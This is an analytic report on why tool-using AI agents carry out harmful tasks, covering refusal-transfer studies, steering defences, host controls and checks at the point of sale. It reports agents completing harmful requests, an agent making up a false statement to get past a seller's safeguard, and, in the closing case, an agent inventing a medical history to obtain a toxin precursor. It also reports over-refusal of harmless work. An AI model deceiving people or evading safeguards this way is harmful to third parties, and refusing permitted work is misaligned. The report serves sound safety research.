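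Standing instructions that described the model as an agent made little difference by themselves. Showing it the tools mattered more, even when the prompt told it to answer in ordinary prose. Showing the tools accounted for 35–88% of the total fall, or 23–62% when the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to make tool calls. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because software looked for tool calls in one setting while a language model judged the replies in the other, but an 84-point drop is too large for scoring to be the main cause.

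None of this shows where in training the problem starts, as Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, came closest to testing where it starts. They trained seven small open-weight models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. The training examples contained no tool calls. They then tested whether the models would fetch a web page to help with other harmful requests.

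The training worked best on Mistral-Nemo, where harmful calls fell by 61.5 points. They fell by 54.8 points in Hermes-3 and by 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and all three models still made about 95% or more of the harmless calls. So training in chat can carry over to actions. In the other four models, the training also damaged ordinary tool use, which makes their results hard to interpret. Each model was trained only once, so the findings are promising but preliminary. They still count against the strongest version of the chat explanation, in which refusing in words and refusing to act are entirely separate skills.

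### Later training on screens

Sun and colleagues suggest that extra training is a second cause. GUI-Owl's developers took a general model that could read images and trained it further to operate phones and computers. Earlier research had found that even a little harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals. None of the specialist screen-operating models in the phone study refused any task, which fits this explanation.

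But the study doesn't compare GUI-Owl with its base model, so the evidence is circumstantial. Qwen3.5-Plus, a general model, refused almost as rarely. Rodríguez and colleagues also saw refusals fall sharply within a single model when they changed only the prompt. Extra training may well widen the gap between recognising harm and refusing, but the gap appears without it.

### When the request gets buried

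A third proposed cause is that the original request becomes less prominent as an agent gathers information. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) call this context dilution in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave 11 models harmful questions about images, with and without tools for zooming in, labelling objects, reading text and running code. With tools, the average share of harmful questions that the models failed to refuse rose from about 32% to 38%, with increases for every model on all three benchmarks. In a separate comparison, Google's image-analysis agent failed to refuse 48.2% of the questions, compared with 33.1% for the same model without the agent features.

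Failures were more common in runs with more tool calls, even for questions that the model had refused without tools. This is weak evidence of dilution, because a model that is already going to refuse has no need to zoom in on the image, so those runs would have fewer tool calls anyway. A better test repeated the original question and image just before the final answer, which reduced failures in every model, by 7.6% on average.

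Takehi and colleagues also propose that tools draw a model's attention toward describing what it sees. When models used tools, 52.3% of their successful refusals opened with a description of the image, compared with about 19% without tools. But this is a difference in style among safe answers, so it does little to explain the unsafe ones. What a tool returns seems to make little difference, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%).

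Dilution can't explain the phone study's main result. Most models accepted nearly everything at the first step, when the agent had seen one screenshot and done nothing. The phone software also repeated the user's goal at every step, and refusals rose as the tasks went on. Dilution is more plausible for agents that work for hours and keep a long history, where the instruction may be thousands of lines back.

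### Whether the chat refusal signal governs actions

Researchers can look inside open-weight models to see what changes when tools appear. At any moment a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The usual method averages these states over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then takes the difference:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The result is a direction r. The dot product x · r measures how far a new state x lies along r, which indicates how harmful the prompt appears inside the model. Earlier work on chat models found that this signal helps produce refusals.

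Gupta and colleagues found that the reading fell in four of their five models when tools were available. In all five, a low reading predicted unsafe tool calls, with a score of 0.76 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when they restored the reading to its chat level, every model except Gemma still made most of the unsafe calls. Where the change helped, the model usually made no tool call at all. Of the calls that remained, 80–96% were unsafe.

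Sun and colleagues found a similar weakening in GUI-Owl and UI-TARS. They identified neurons, about 4,000 in GUI-Owl, that responded more to harmful questions than to harmless ones. These neurons were much less active when the model had to carry out a harmful task than when it had to judge the same task. The comparison is slightly unfair because the judging prompt contains the word "harmful" and the researchers had picked the neurons using written questions. But increasing the neurons' activity restored many refusals, so the neurons have some influence on what the model does.

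Rodríguez and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their eight models, a harm reading calibrated on chat still separated harmful tool requests from harmless ones fairly well, scoring 0.76 to 0.91 on the same scale. But the threshold for refusal was higher with tools, so a model would act on a request whose reading would have led it to refuse in chat. The difference was largest for the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, where refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. The harm reading also depended on somewhat different sets of neurons in the two settings. Refusals were more fragile with tools as well. The same automated attack overcame 92% of Qwen3-8B's tool-use refusals but 25% of its chat refusals.

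The two teams disagree less than their terms suggest. Gupta and colleagues measure a "refusal direction" and Rodríguez and colleagues a "harm direction", but both teams compute it by subtracting the model's activations on harmless prompts from its activations on harmful ones. Both also found that the measure shifted when the model was given tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found shifts of similar size along random directions, which suggests that tools change the model's whole internal state rather than specifically weakening its representation of harm. Gupta and colleagues' main results don't include this check for the drop they report. Their result for Llama-3.1-70B fits the threshold account better, because the measure barely changed and 23% of the model's refusals still failed to carry over.

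Nawal and colleagues' results fall between the two. They pushed seven models along the direction associated with written refusals and measured how often the models then called the tool. Compared with a random push of the same size, calls fell by 71.4 points in one model and rose by 11.9 in another, and three models showed essentially no effect. The signal behind chat refusals therefore influences actions in many models but doesn't reliably control them. All this work used open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, mostly with written reasoning switched off. The hosted models behind popular agents could behave differently.

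### Four defences and their costs

If models can already recognise harm, a developer may only need to make them use that ability. Sun and colleagues tried four ways to do this. They measured misuse on the 144 recorded tasks and usefulness on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 ordinary phone tasks.

| Defence | Model | Refused misuse | Completed misuse | Completed ordinary tasks | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
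| Safety prompt | Seed-2.0-Pro | 8.3% → 27.8% | 27.1% → 16.0% | 71.6% → 69.9% | None |
| Safety prompt | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% → 0% | 48.6% → 52.1% | 61.2% → 57.8% | 27% more time |
| Self-reflection | Seed-2.0-Pro | 8.3% → 95.1% | 27.1% → 1.4% | 71.6% → 67.3% | 2.7 times the time and tokens |
| Self-reflection | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% → 47.9% | 48.6% → 8.3% | 61.2% → 56.0% | 3.5 times the time, 3 times the tokens |
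| Activation steering, mildest setting | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% → 62.5% | 48.6% → 6.9% | 61.2% → 59.7% | About 10% more time |

The safety prompt, a reminder added to the model's standing instructions, adds almost no overhead. It helped the two large models somewhat but did not improve the small models' refusal rates. Other researchers got similarly uneven results. Gupta and colleagues found that safety instructions cut Gemma's transfer failures from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 63% to 39%. The prompts that Nawal and colleagues tested cut harmful calls by about 14 percentage points on average. Even with their strongest combination, between 6% and 72% of harmful requests still ended in a call, depending on the model.

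The self-reflection prompt instructs the model to check whether an output it has just produced is harmful, and to refuse if so. It was by far the most effective prompt, raising Qwen3.5-Plus's refusal rate on misuse tasks from 2.8% to 88.2%. Sun and colleagues say that neither prompt substantially raised refusals in the small models, but their figures for GUI-Owl show a larger rise than this suggests. But with self-reflection, a Seed-2.0-Pro task took nearly eight minutes on average instead of three, and used 2.7 times as many tokens, the units of text by which companies charge. At Seed's prices, that would raise the cost of a task from about 4 cents to 10. A company could accept the added cost and delay for a bank transfer, but users might not tolerate the wait for every errand.

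Activation steering changes the model's internal state directly. Just before the model produces its first action, the method adds a small amount to each safety neuron:

new activation = a + αv

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, v is its share of the safety direction, and α sets the strength. Stronger settings raised GUI-Owl's refusals only slightly, to about 65%, and reduced its success on ordinary tasks from 59.7% to 57.4%.

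Gupta and colleagues found that steering disrupted much more harmless tool use. At the strongest setting that left Qwen3-14B coherent, unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24%, but harmless tool use also fell from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, the settings that stopped nearly all unsafe calls also stopped 87–90% of harmless ones. Their method was less targeted because it pushed along a single direction instead of adjusting thousands of chosen neurons at one point. Their harmless requests were also harder to distinguish from the harmful ones because both came from the same sensitive fields, such as healthcare and law. Tests on AndroidWorld's everyday tasks probably underestimate how much a defence would disrupt a nurse's or lawyer's harmless requests.

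The fourth defence is a separate detector that checks only the user's request, before the agent starts. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny open-weight model, caught all 144 misuse tasks but flagged 11.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4-medium, used in the same way, missed 3.5% of the misuse tasks and flagged 9% of the harmless ones. Sun and colleagues consider the detector the best compromise, partly because it needs no access to the agent's internals.

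Because harmful requests are rare, most of the tiny detector's flags would be false alarms. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, then out of 100,000 requests it would flag all 100 harmful ones and about 11,100 honest ones, which is too many for any company to block. A company could instead use the detector to decide which tasks need self-reflection. About one task in nine would then take 2.7 times as long, so average running time would rise by about 19%, compared with 170% if every task used self-reflection. Sun and colleagues didn't test this combination, and self-reflection might make mistakes on the same honest requests as the detector.

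Software can block forbidden tool calls as they happen, but it doesn't make the model more cautious. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls just as often when such software was active. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), based on tests of agents in one simulated setting, warns that blocking can hide persistent attempts from anyone who measures only the damage.

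A person who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out all of these defences.

### Harm that the model cannot see

Getting models to act on the harm they recognise won't help when the request contains no sign of it. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is normal in misuse, because whether an output does harm depends on how somebody uses it, and a person with bad intentions can keep that information from the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails people a link to a malicious page. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. A model asked to write it isn't shown the page, so it could refuse reliably only by refusing to write any emails.

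Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked sites. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. They also see some use in safety training. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements about where to put them don't help. Since Narayanan and Kapoor already accept exceptions, the dispute is largely about how many there are.

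In the phone study, Qwen3.5-Plus carried out covert tasks even though it had enough information to recognise them as harmful. About 81 of the 144 tasks were covert, and the model failed to recognise only ten tasks in total. Even if all ten were covert, it recognised about 88% of the covert tasks from the instruction and a screenshot of the phone. Missing context therefore does not appear to be the main problem for these tasks as written.

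The researchers wrote incriminating details into their instructions, so many of the instructions reveal more than a careful fraudster would. The harmless tasks were a random selection of phone tasks, not honest versions of the same requests. Suppose a satisfied customer and a paid reviewer each ask an agent to post the same five-star review. Because the model receives identical words, it can only accept both or refuse both, however well its developer trained it. The study has no such pairs, so it can't show how often this happens.

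Nawal and colleagues' results also give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral one changed tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the harmful topic. The models responded mainly to what the user said they wanted to do, and a malicious user can choose how to describe that.

### What an agent can see that a chatbot cannot

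Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mostly about models that produce text. An agent has access to much more information. If it sets up the fraudulent page as well as writing the email, it has information about both parts of the scheme. It may also have data on who will receive a message, what the user bought last week, or how many reviews it has already posted that day.

Zhou and colleagues' 600 office tasks test whether agents use this kind of information. In each task, the agent can recognise the harm only by combining facts from different screens. Each task also has a harmless version and a version in which the user states the danger in one sentence. The open-weight and other widely available models tested as general-purpose agents carried out the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs when they had to work out the danger themselves. When the user stated the danger, the rate fell to 1.1–22.0%.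 The models completed at least 91.8% of the harmless versions, so they were able to do the work.

Agents had opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of the runs where the task led to it, but they didn't act on what they had read. The same warning stopped them far more often when it came from the user than when it appeared on a screen, but a malicious user won't give that warning.

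Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better, with all five versions tested carrying out the harmful action in 3.6% of runs or fewer. Three achieved this partly by leaving work unfinished, completing only 24.2–65.5% of the harmless twins. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, on its low-effort setting, carried out the harmful action in 3.6% of runs while completing 83.6% of the harmless twins. A model can therefore make good use of context that no single screen provides, at least when nobody is trying to hide it. Zhou and colleagues didn't test users who tried to hide that context.

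The gap between judging and acting best explains why agents carry out tasks where the harm is in the instruction or in the agent's own conduct. These tasks include threats, insults, openly described scams, and an order to report the same person's account repeatedly. The gap also explains why the agent in the Fudan case study used a false statement to get past a seller's safeguard. The agent made up the statement itself, so it wasn't missing any context. Better training or a second check could prevent much of this.

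Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for requests to write a single review, send a friendly message that begins a fraud, or buy an everyday product for a purpose the user doesn't mention. A stricter model that refused such requests would mostly be refusing honest people. Someone who can see more of an account's activity has a better chance of spotting misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that examining hundreds of its requests afterwards is much easier than judging each one as it arrives. Whether a model can recognise a dangerous purchase depends on how much the order reveals.

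The phone study's users stated their aims plainly because the agents rarely objected. If developers get agents to refuse tasks they recognise as harmful, people set on causing harm will have a reason to say less about their aims, and more misuse will look harmless, as the satisfied customer's review did.

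## What the company running the agent can do, and agents that no company runs

A user who hides a harmful purpose from the model may still reveal it to the company running the agent, which can combine weeks of requests with payment details and a record of every action. The company can also add checks outside the model that work whether or not the model refuses.

| Control | What the host examines | When it acts | Cost to honest users |
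|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | One action, such as a payment | Just before the action | A pause and a tap |
| Spending or rate limit | The account's running total | When the total reaches the limit | Small for most people |
| Blocked goods and sites | The item or web address | Before the agent orders or opens the page | Some lawful errands by hand |
| Separate classifier | Requests, tool calls and replies | During the task | Some mistaken blocks |
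| Vetted access | The customer's identity and purpose | Before use | Paperwork and delay |
| Account ban | The account's history | After suspicious activity | Loss of the agent, if the host is wrong |
| Police report | The account's history | After a serious case | Loss of privacy, and perhaps an investigation |

Much of the published detail on these controls comes from OpenAI's safety reports on two earlier agents, Operator and ChatGPT agent. Dots and Muse do more of their work unsupervised, so some of the older results may not apply to them.

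### Confirmations and limits

A confirmation prompt makes the agent wait for the user's approval before it pays, sends a message or deletes something. It is meant to catch mistakes, and it does this well. In a trial described in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent attempted 100 everyday tasks without safeguards and made 13 errors. Five were hard to undo or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person. Safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the later agent asked for approval in at least 91% of the cases that called for it, including every financial transaction in the test.

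Meta also requires users to approve each Muse purchase separately, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Prompts like this help only if the agent asks at the right moment and the user pays attention. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer the man's address and arranged a pickup before he realised anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or relied on approval he had already given.

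A confirmation prompt won't stop a user who wants the harm, because that user will approve the action. In its summary of risks for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lists confirmations as a protection against prompt injection and the agent's mistakes, but not against harmful requests. For harmful requests, it lists safety training and Watch Mode, which pauses the agent in sensitive places, such as an email account, whenever the user stops watching.

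An offender can watch and approve, so neither feature blocks the harm directly. But both take up the offender's time, which matters when the harm depends on volume. Suppose that approving a message takes three seconds. A thousand approvals would take 50 minutes, while doing the same work by hand at 78 seconds a task would take nearly 22 hours. With confirmations, the offender would still save about 96% of the time. Watch Mode would remove most of that saving, because the commercial models in the phone study were not much faster than a person, and most were probably slower. But constant supervision also defeats much of the purpose of an agent. Muse carries on comparing products after the user closes the app, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots as "always-on".

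Dots users also decide what their agents may do on their own, and can add custom rules. These settings help an honest user control an agent, but an offender has no reason to choose strict ones.

A spending limit caps the losses from a mistake or a stolen account. It does little to stop dangerous purchases, which can be cheap. Hosts also have commercial reasons to raise such limits, as Meta and Stripe did in Muse's first week.

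A daily limit on how many messages, posts or reports an account can send looks more useful against deliberate misuse. The host doesn't have to guess the user's intent, and few honest people would reach a generous limit. With a cap of 50 a day, sending a thousand abusive messages would take 20 days. An offender with ten accounts could do it in two days, however, so the limit works only if the host can link the same person's accounts. OpenAI forbids users to bypass its rate limits, but neither system card gives any measure of how much abuse the limits prevent.

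### Blocked goods and websites

Some rules apply whatever the user's reason. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT agent should not buy regulated goods, gamble, transfer money between accounts or look up personal details that people reasonably expect to stay private. A prohibited type of task is easier to recognise than a user's intention, but these rules also deny honest users help with every lawful task of that type. For example, someone with a valid licence to buy a regulated product has to place the order themselves.

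OpenAI relies largely on the model to enforce this policy, so the policy is only as reliable as the model's refusals. In the company's tests, ChatGPT agent refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling, and 98.5% of tasks that would have invaded someone's privacy. It refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for an earlier version of Operator that used OpenAI's o3 model.

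These rates are far higher than most in the phone study. OpenAI chose its own tasks, which probably included more openly illicit requests than the phone tasks did. Most of the phone tasks involved posts, messages and reviews.

The original Operator also shows that a strict agent can refuse many harmless requests. OpenAI had tuned it to be especially cautious, and it wrongly refused 45% of the harmless requests in ChatGPT's standard test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the chat model underneath it. In a later comparison by OpenAI, the o3 version reduced mistaken refusals from 30% to 13% and raised refusals of illicit tasks from 97% to 100%. Much of the original problem therefore came from the model's poor ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, and not from the policy itself.

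OpenAI also blocks its agents from opening certain websites that it associates with illicit activity. Software can enforce such a list without relying on the model's judgement, and few honest users will miss the sites. But the phone study's tasks took place in 27 popular apps, and an agent that couldn't open popular apps would be useless. A list of regulated goods has a similar gap, because it leaves out ordinary, legal products that can be used to hurt people.

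### Classifiers that check the model's work

A classifier is a second model that checks the agent's inputs and outputs. It can stop a user who wants to cause harm even if the agent doesn't refuse.

Two classifiers for biological threats cover all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. A fast one checks the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the final reply for anything related to biology. If it flags something, a slower reasoning model classifies the content under OpenAI's list of biological risks and determines whether the user may see it. Checking tool calls is important because an agent can make a forbidden call and still refuse in its written reply, as Cartagena and Teixeira found.

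In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and about 74% of what it flagged was about biology. Its false alarms do little harm because they only send more content to the second model, a reasoning model, whose errors matter more. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of the conversations it flagged should have been allowed. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

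The published figures allow a rough estimate of what the classifiers add. Without them, the model gave unsafe answers to about 12% of the challenging prompts written by testers with biology-related doctorates. If the two classifiers performed as well on those answers as in their own tests, together they would catch about 80% of them (0.96 × 0.84), and unsafe answers would reach the user for about 2.4% of the prompts.

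The true figure could be higher, because prompts that get past the model may also be unusually likely to get past the classifiers. It could also be lower, because the difficult set included conversations that had got past an earlier version of the reasoning model. SecureBio's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its production safeguards is more direct evidence that a host control can make up for a weak refusal, at least in a narrow field.

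Meta uses separate classifiers too. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer with two isolated parts. The agent works in one, and the classifiers and the user's login details are in the other, so the agent can't switch off the classifiers even if somebody hijacks it. All the agent's contact with the outside world also passes through a component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override.

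Meta says it chose this design because the agent will make mistakes and attackers will plant instructions in the material it reads. Meta pays researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. The classifiers are also meant to control "frontier risk", the industry's term for the gravest dangers from advanced models. The same system could block a harmful request from the user, but only if Meta trains the classifiers to recognise it.

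Everyday misuse is harder to classify than biological weapons work. Few honest people need help with anything close to a weapon, so a company can be strict about those requests, but millions of honest people post reviews and send messages to strangers. The request-only detector that Sun and colleagues tested, for instance, raised too many false alarms for a company to block every flagged request.

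### Vetted access and knowing who the user is

A host can be stricter with the public if it gives qualified professionals separate access. In 2025 OpenAI was building a trusted access programme for work such as biodefence. It would consider an applicant's purpose, biosafety and security before granting access to a less restricted agent. That agent would answer questions on dual-use biology in detail but still refuse to help with weapons. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos follows the same principle.

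Vetting suits fields where honest users are few and have institutions to vouch for them. An independent researcher may struggle to qualify, and no host could vet everyone who wants to post a restaurant review. Professional standing is also imperfect evidence of good intentions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* discusses a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Several of the report's biological cases involved researchers whose work had possible dual uses, and Anthropic acknowledged that beneficial and harmful purposes are often hard to tell apart.

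A host can't ban a person it can't distinguish from other users. Many people reach OpenAI's models through another company's product. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that those companies send a scrambled identifier for each user, which would let OpenAI tell users apart without learning their names. Without identifiers, OpenAI may have to either act against the whole product or rely on the other company to find the offender.

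Privacy commitments to business customers also limit what a host can see. In 2026 OpenAI previewed a system for customers who don't want it to retain their data. Automated safety checks would still run, but OpenAI would see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chose to share more. This would protect information such as trade secrets and medical records, but it would also make it harder for OpenAI's investigators to piece together requests that look harmless one at a time. The customer would receive the full alert, which is sensible when an employee is misusing the agent but not when the customer is the offender.

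### Bans, police reports and how long they take

OpenAI uses automated systems and human experts to look for people who try to create biological threats with ChatGPT agent. The company bans them, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. For other kinds of misuse, it promises automated and human review and "appropriate action". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still lists monitoring alongside safeguards that block requests.

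Banning a user prevents harm only if the ban comes in time. OpenAI says it would detect a dangerous user of ChatGPT agent before severe biological harm occurred. This is plausible partly because the company expects such a user to need the model persistently for weeks or months, which gives it many chances to notice. It has far fewer chances to catch a purchase, because the agent can place an order in minutes. A reviewer who looks at the account the next day is too late to stop the order, though a quick warning to the seller or the police might still stop the parcel.

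Fraud and harassment fall in between, because the harm accumulates. If an offender sends messages at a steady rate for T days and the host bans the account on day D, the ban prevents this share of the harm:

1 − D/T

A ban on day 10 of a 30-day campaign would prevent two-thirds of it. But if the offender opens a new account after each ban and each account lasts ten days, the bans do little more than delay the campaign while the offender sets up the accounts. How much a ban prevents therefore depends on how quickly the host detects the misuse and how often banned users return. Neither of OpenAI's system cards reports either number.

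Anthropic's threat report has the advantage of describing real cases. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case and passed information to the authorities and other companies where appropriate. But a company can describe only the misuse it finds, so these cases don't show what share of offenders Anthropic catches. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's account also doesn't include detection times, and a case would count as disrupted whether Anthropic stopped the offender after an hour or after three months.

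Hosts could fill this gap without revealing how their detection works. For each kind of harm, they could publish the median time from an account's first harmful request to its suspension and the share of banned users who came back. With the host's consent, outside evaluators could plant test accounts to estimate how many offenders the host never notices.

### Agents on a home computer

All of these controls require a company between the user and the model, so none applies to an open-weight model running on somebody's own computer. Sun and colleagues measured how fast three small open-weight models ran on ordinary consumer hardware. None of the three models ever refused.

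| Model | Run by | Seconds per task | Cost per task | Ordinary phone tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | A company | 320 | 21.5 cents | Not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A company | 229 | 21.1 cents | Not measured |
| GPT-5.4-medium | A company | 204 | 12.1 cents | Not measured |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | A company | 272 | 3.8 cents | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | A company | 508 | 1.4 cents | 74.1% |
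| AutoGLM-Phone | The user | 89 | Negligible | 68.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | The user | 58 | Negligible | 61.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | The user | 44 | Negligible | 30.2% |
| Person working by hand | – | 78 | – | – |

GUI-Owl and UI-TARS each fit on one high-end consumer graphics card, and both were faster than a person.

The published times and costs are probably too high. Sun and colleagues call them averages, but each cost is 30 times the model's cost per step, and 30 was the maximum number of steps in a run. All eight model times are also multiples of 0.3 seconds, which is consistent with multiplying a time per step by 30. If so, the figures are for a task that uses all 30 steps. A ten-step task would take a third as long, and the three local agents would be roughly three to five times faster than a person.

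Sun and colleagues conclude from these results that the three local models may already be good, fast and cheap enough for automated misuse at scale. The case is strong for AutoGLM-Phone and GUI-Owl, which completed most of the misuse tasks on a real phone. It is weaker for UI-TARS, which the team didn't test on a real phone and which completed fewer than a third of ordinary phone tasks. UI-TARS qualifies because the team set a low bar for ability of 27% on the recorded tasks, just below Seed-2.0-Pro's score.

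An organised fraud group could easily afford hosted models too. A thousand tasks would cost at most about $38 with Seed-2.0-Pro and $215 with Gemini-3.1-Pro. The bigger advantage of a local agent is that nobody can refuse, ban or report its user.

A company may still be running an open-weight model. Qwen3.5-Plus corresponds to an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, far too many for a home graphics card, and the researchers used it through its developer's service. Most people who want a very large open model will have to rent it from a company, which could apply the same checks as any other host. Host controls are easiest to avoid with small models, which were good enough for the phone tasks.

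Sun and colleagues call the misuse of locally run models an open problem and hope that future work will build safety into the models themselves. A determined user could undo such training, because they control the model's files as well as its instructions. But many people would run the model as downloaded, so refusals would still stop some misuse even if altering the model could remove them. The small models in the study currently lack even that protection.

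### How far open models undermine hosted safeguards

Open models change little for a one-off purchase, because placing the order by hand is much easier than installing a model and connecting it to a phone.

Open models matter much more for harm done by volume, where working by hand is a poor substitute. The earlier example of mass messaging assumed that no other agent would do the job and that 90% of refused users would continue by hand at a tenth of the volume. This made s, the share of the harm that remains after a refusal, 0.09. Suppose instead that one in ten refused users still gives up, some install a local agent and keep their full volume, and the rest work by hand.

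| Refused users who install a local agent | Harm that remains after a refusal (s) | Fall in total harm when the hosted agent's pass rate drops from 80% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 59% |
| 50% | 0.54 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 6% |

With these invented numbers, hosted safeguards remain valuable if most offenders don't switch, but lose most of their value if nearly all do. The calculation assumes every offender starts with the same volume of messages. But the people responsible for the most messages have the strongest reason to install a local agent, so s could be high even if only a few offenders switch.

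There is little direct evidence on how many would. Threat reports can't settle the question, because a company has records only of people who used its own service, and nobody keeps comparable records of models on home computers. Anthropic's cases show that some people attempt dangerous work on a hosted service, which weakly supports the view that many offenders use whatever is convenient. The cases don't show what share of all offenders these people make up, and some may have chosen a hosted model because it was more capable, not because it was convenient.

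The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months, so a control on a hosted model can delay misuse that needs the strongest model available. The phone tasks did not need such a strong model. For routine fraud and harassment, the practical difference between using a hosted agent and a local one is the effort of setting up the local agent, which will shrink as soon as somebody packages one as a simple app.

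Hosted services also leave evidence. An account may link a harmful request to a payment card, a device and a login history, which can help the police and may deter people who know about it. A local agent still leaves traces with the shops and platforms it uses, but no host is watching for a pattern across them. Stricter limits on a hosted agent may therefore push the most determined users to a model that nobody monitors, and refusal rates don't measure that effect. This matters little for casual users, most of whom will probably give up or do less harm by hand. When someone is planning serious violence, an early report to the police could be more useful than another refusal.

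## Checks at the shop, the pharmacy and the payment

An agent on a home computer isn't run by a hosting company, but it still has to buy from shops and pay through payment firms that its user doesn't control. A person ordering by hand has to do the same. A check at the point of sale can therefore cover every order, whether an agent or a person places it, if the check relies on something a dishonest buyer can't simply make up.

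### What a seller and a payment firm can know

An online shop gets most of its information about a new customer from the customer. It can check some of this against records that someone else keeps.

| Fact | What the buyer supplies | Independent record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A name | An identity document or a bank's customer records |
| Age | A date of birth or a ticked box | An identity document or an official database |
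| Address | A typed address | The card issuer's billing address |
| Payment history | Nothing | The shop's past orders and the bank's past transactions |
| Medical need | Answers to a doctor's questions | Health records or an examination |
| Purpose | A statement | Usually none, though a licence can make the statement more plausible |
| Whether software placed the order | The agent's own identification, if it gives any | A digital signature from a registered agent |

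A bank normally checks its customers' identities before opening an account, while the shop has the list of items but often only a typed name to go with it. An order that would worry someone who had both the verified identity and the list can look ordinary to each company separately.

A buyer's purpose is the hardest fact to check, because nobody keeps a record of what buyers plan to do. Sellers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a licence, a line of business or a normal order quantity. This evidence helps show whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the goods, but a licensed buyer can still plan to misuse them.

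An agent that negotiates in writing may reveal more about its user than a form would. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), researchers gave buying agents a description of a consumer with no dollar figure in it. A seller's AI model then estimated how much the consumer would pay from the conversation alone. Its estimates rose almost exactly dollar for dollar with the true figure (slope 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.05). A seller might look for signs of a harmful purpose in the same way, though shops seem more likely to use the technique to set prices. The experiment measured only willingness to pay, and the descriptions involved no deliberate concealment. The technique also requires a conversation with the seller, which an agent tapping through an ordinary shopping app doesn't have.

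### Why agents weaken declarations

A check that relies on the buyer's word still stops some people. Some won't lie to get the goods, and others would lie but don't know what a convincing answer looks like. Let w be the share of ineligible buyers who are willing to lie, and k the share of those who can do it convincingly. The check's pass rate for ineligible buyers is then

q = w × k

Suppose w is 50% and k is 40%, so that a declaration lets through 20% of ineligible buyers. An agent that writes a false answer on request could raise k to nearly 100%, because language models are good at writing plausible text. If the agent also makes up the answer unprompted, the buyer no longer has to be willing to lie. The table compares these cases with a record check that wrongly passes 5% of ineligible buyers. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

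| Who answers the questions | Ineligible buyers who pass a declaration | Ineligible buyers who pass a record check |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer, by hand | 20% | 5% |
| An agent that lies when told to | 50% | 5% |
| An agent that lies unprompted | 100% | 5% |

The last column stays the same only if agents are no better than people at obtaining false records, and that may change. Even so, the comparison suggests that agents weaken declarations much more than they weaken record checks.

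Record checks turn away some honest people whose records are missing or wrong. Suppose that 100 of a shop's 100,000 customers are ineligible, and that a record check wrongly rejects 2% of the rest, or about 2,000 people. When everyone fills in the form by hand, the record check stops 15 more ineligible buyers than the declaration does, and the shop turns away about 133 honest customers for each one. If every ineligible buyer has an agent that lies unprompted, the record check stops 95 more than the declaration does, and the shop turns away about 21 honest customers for each one. A check that used to reject too many honest customers to be worthwhile may therefore become justified for dangerous goods, even if it would still make no sense for most of what a shop sells.

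### The prescription case

In Sun and colleagues' case study of dangerous purchases, a user asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to buy a precursor of a highly toxic substance. The sale required a prescription. Without being told to deceive anyone, the agent declared an invented medical history, obtained a prescription from an online doctor, and paid for the order.

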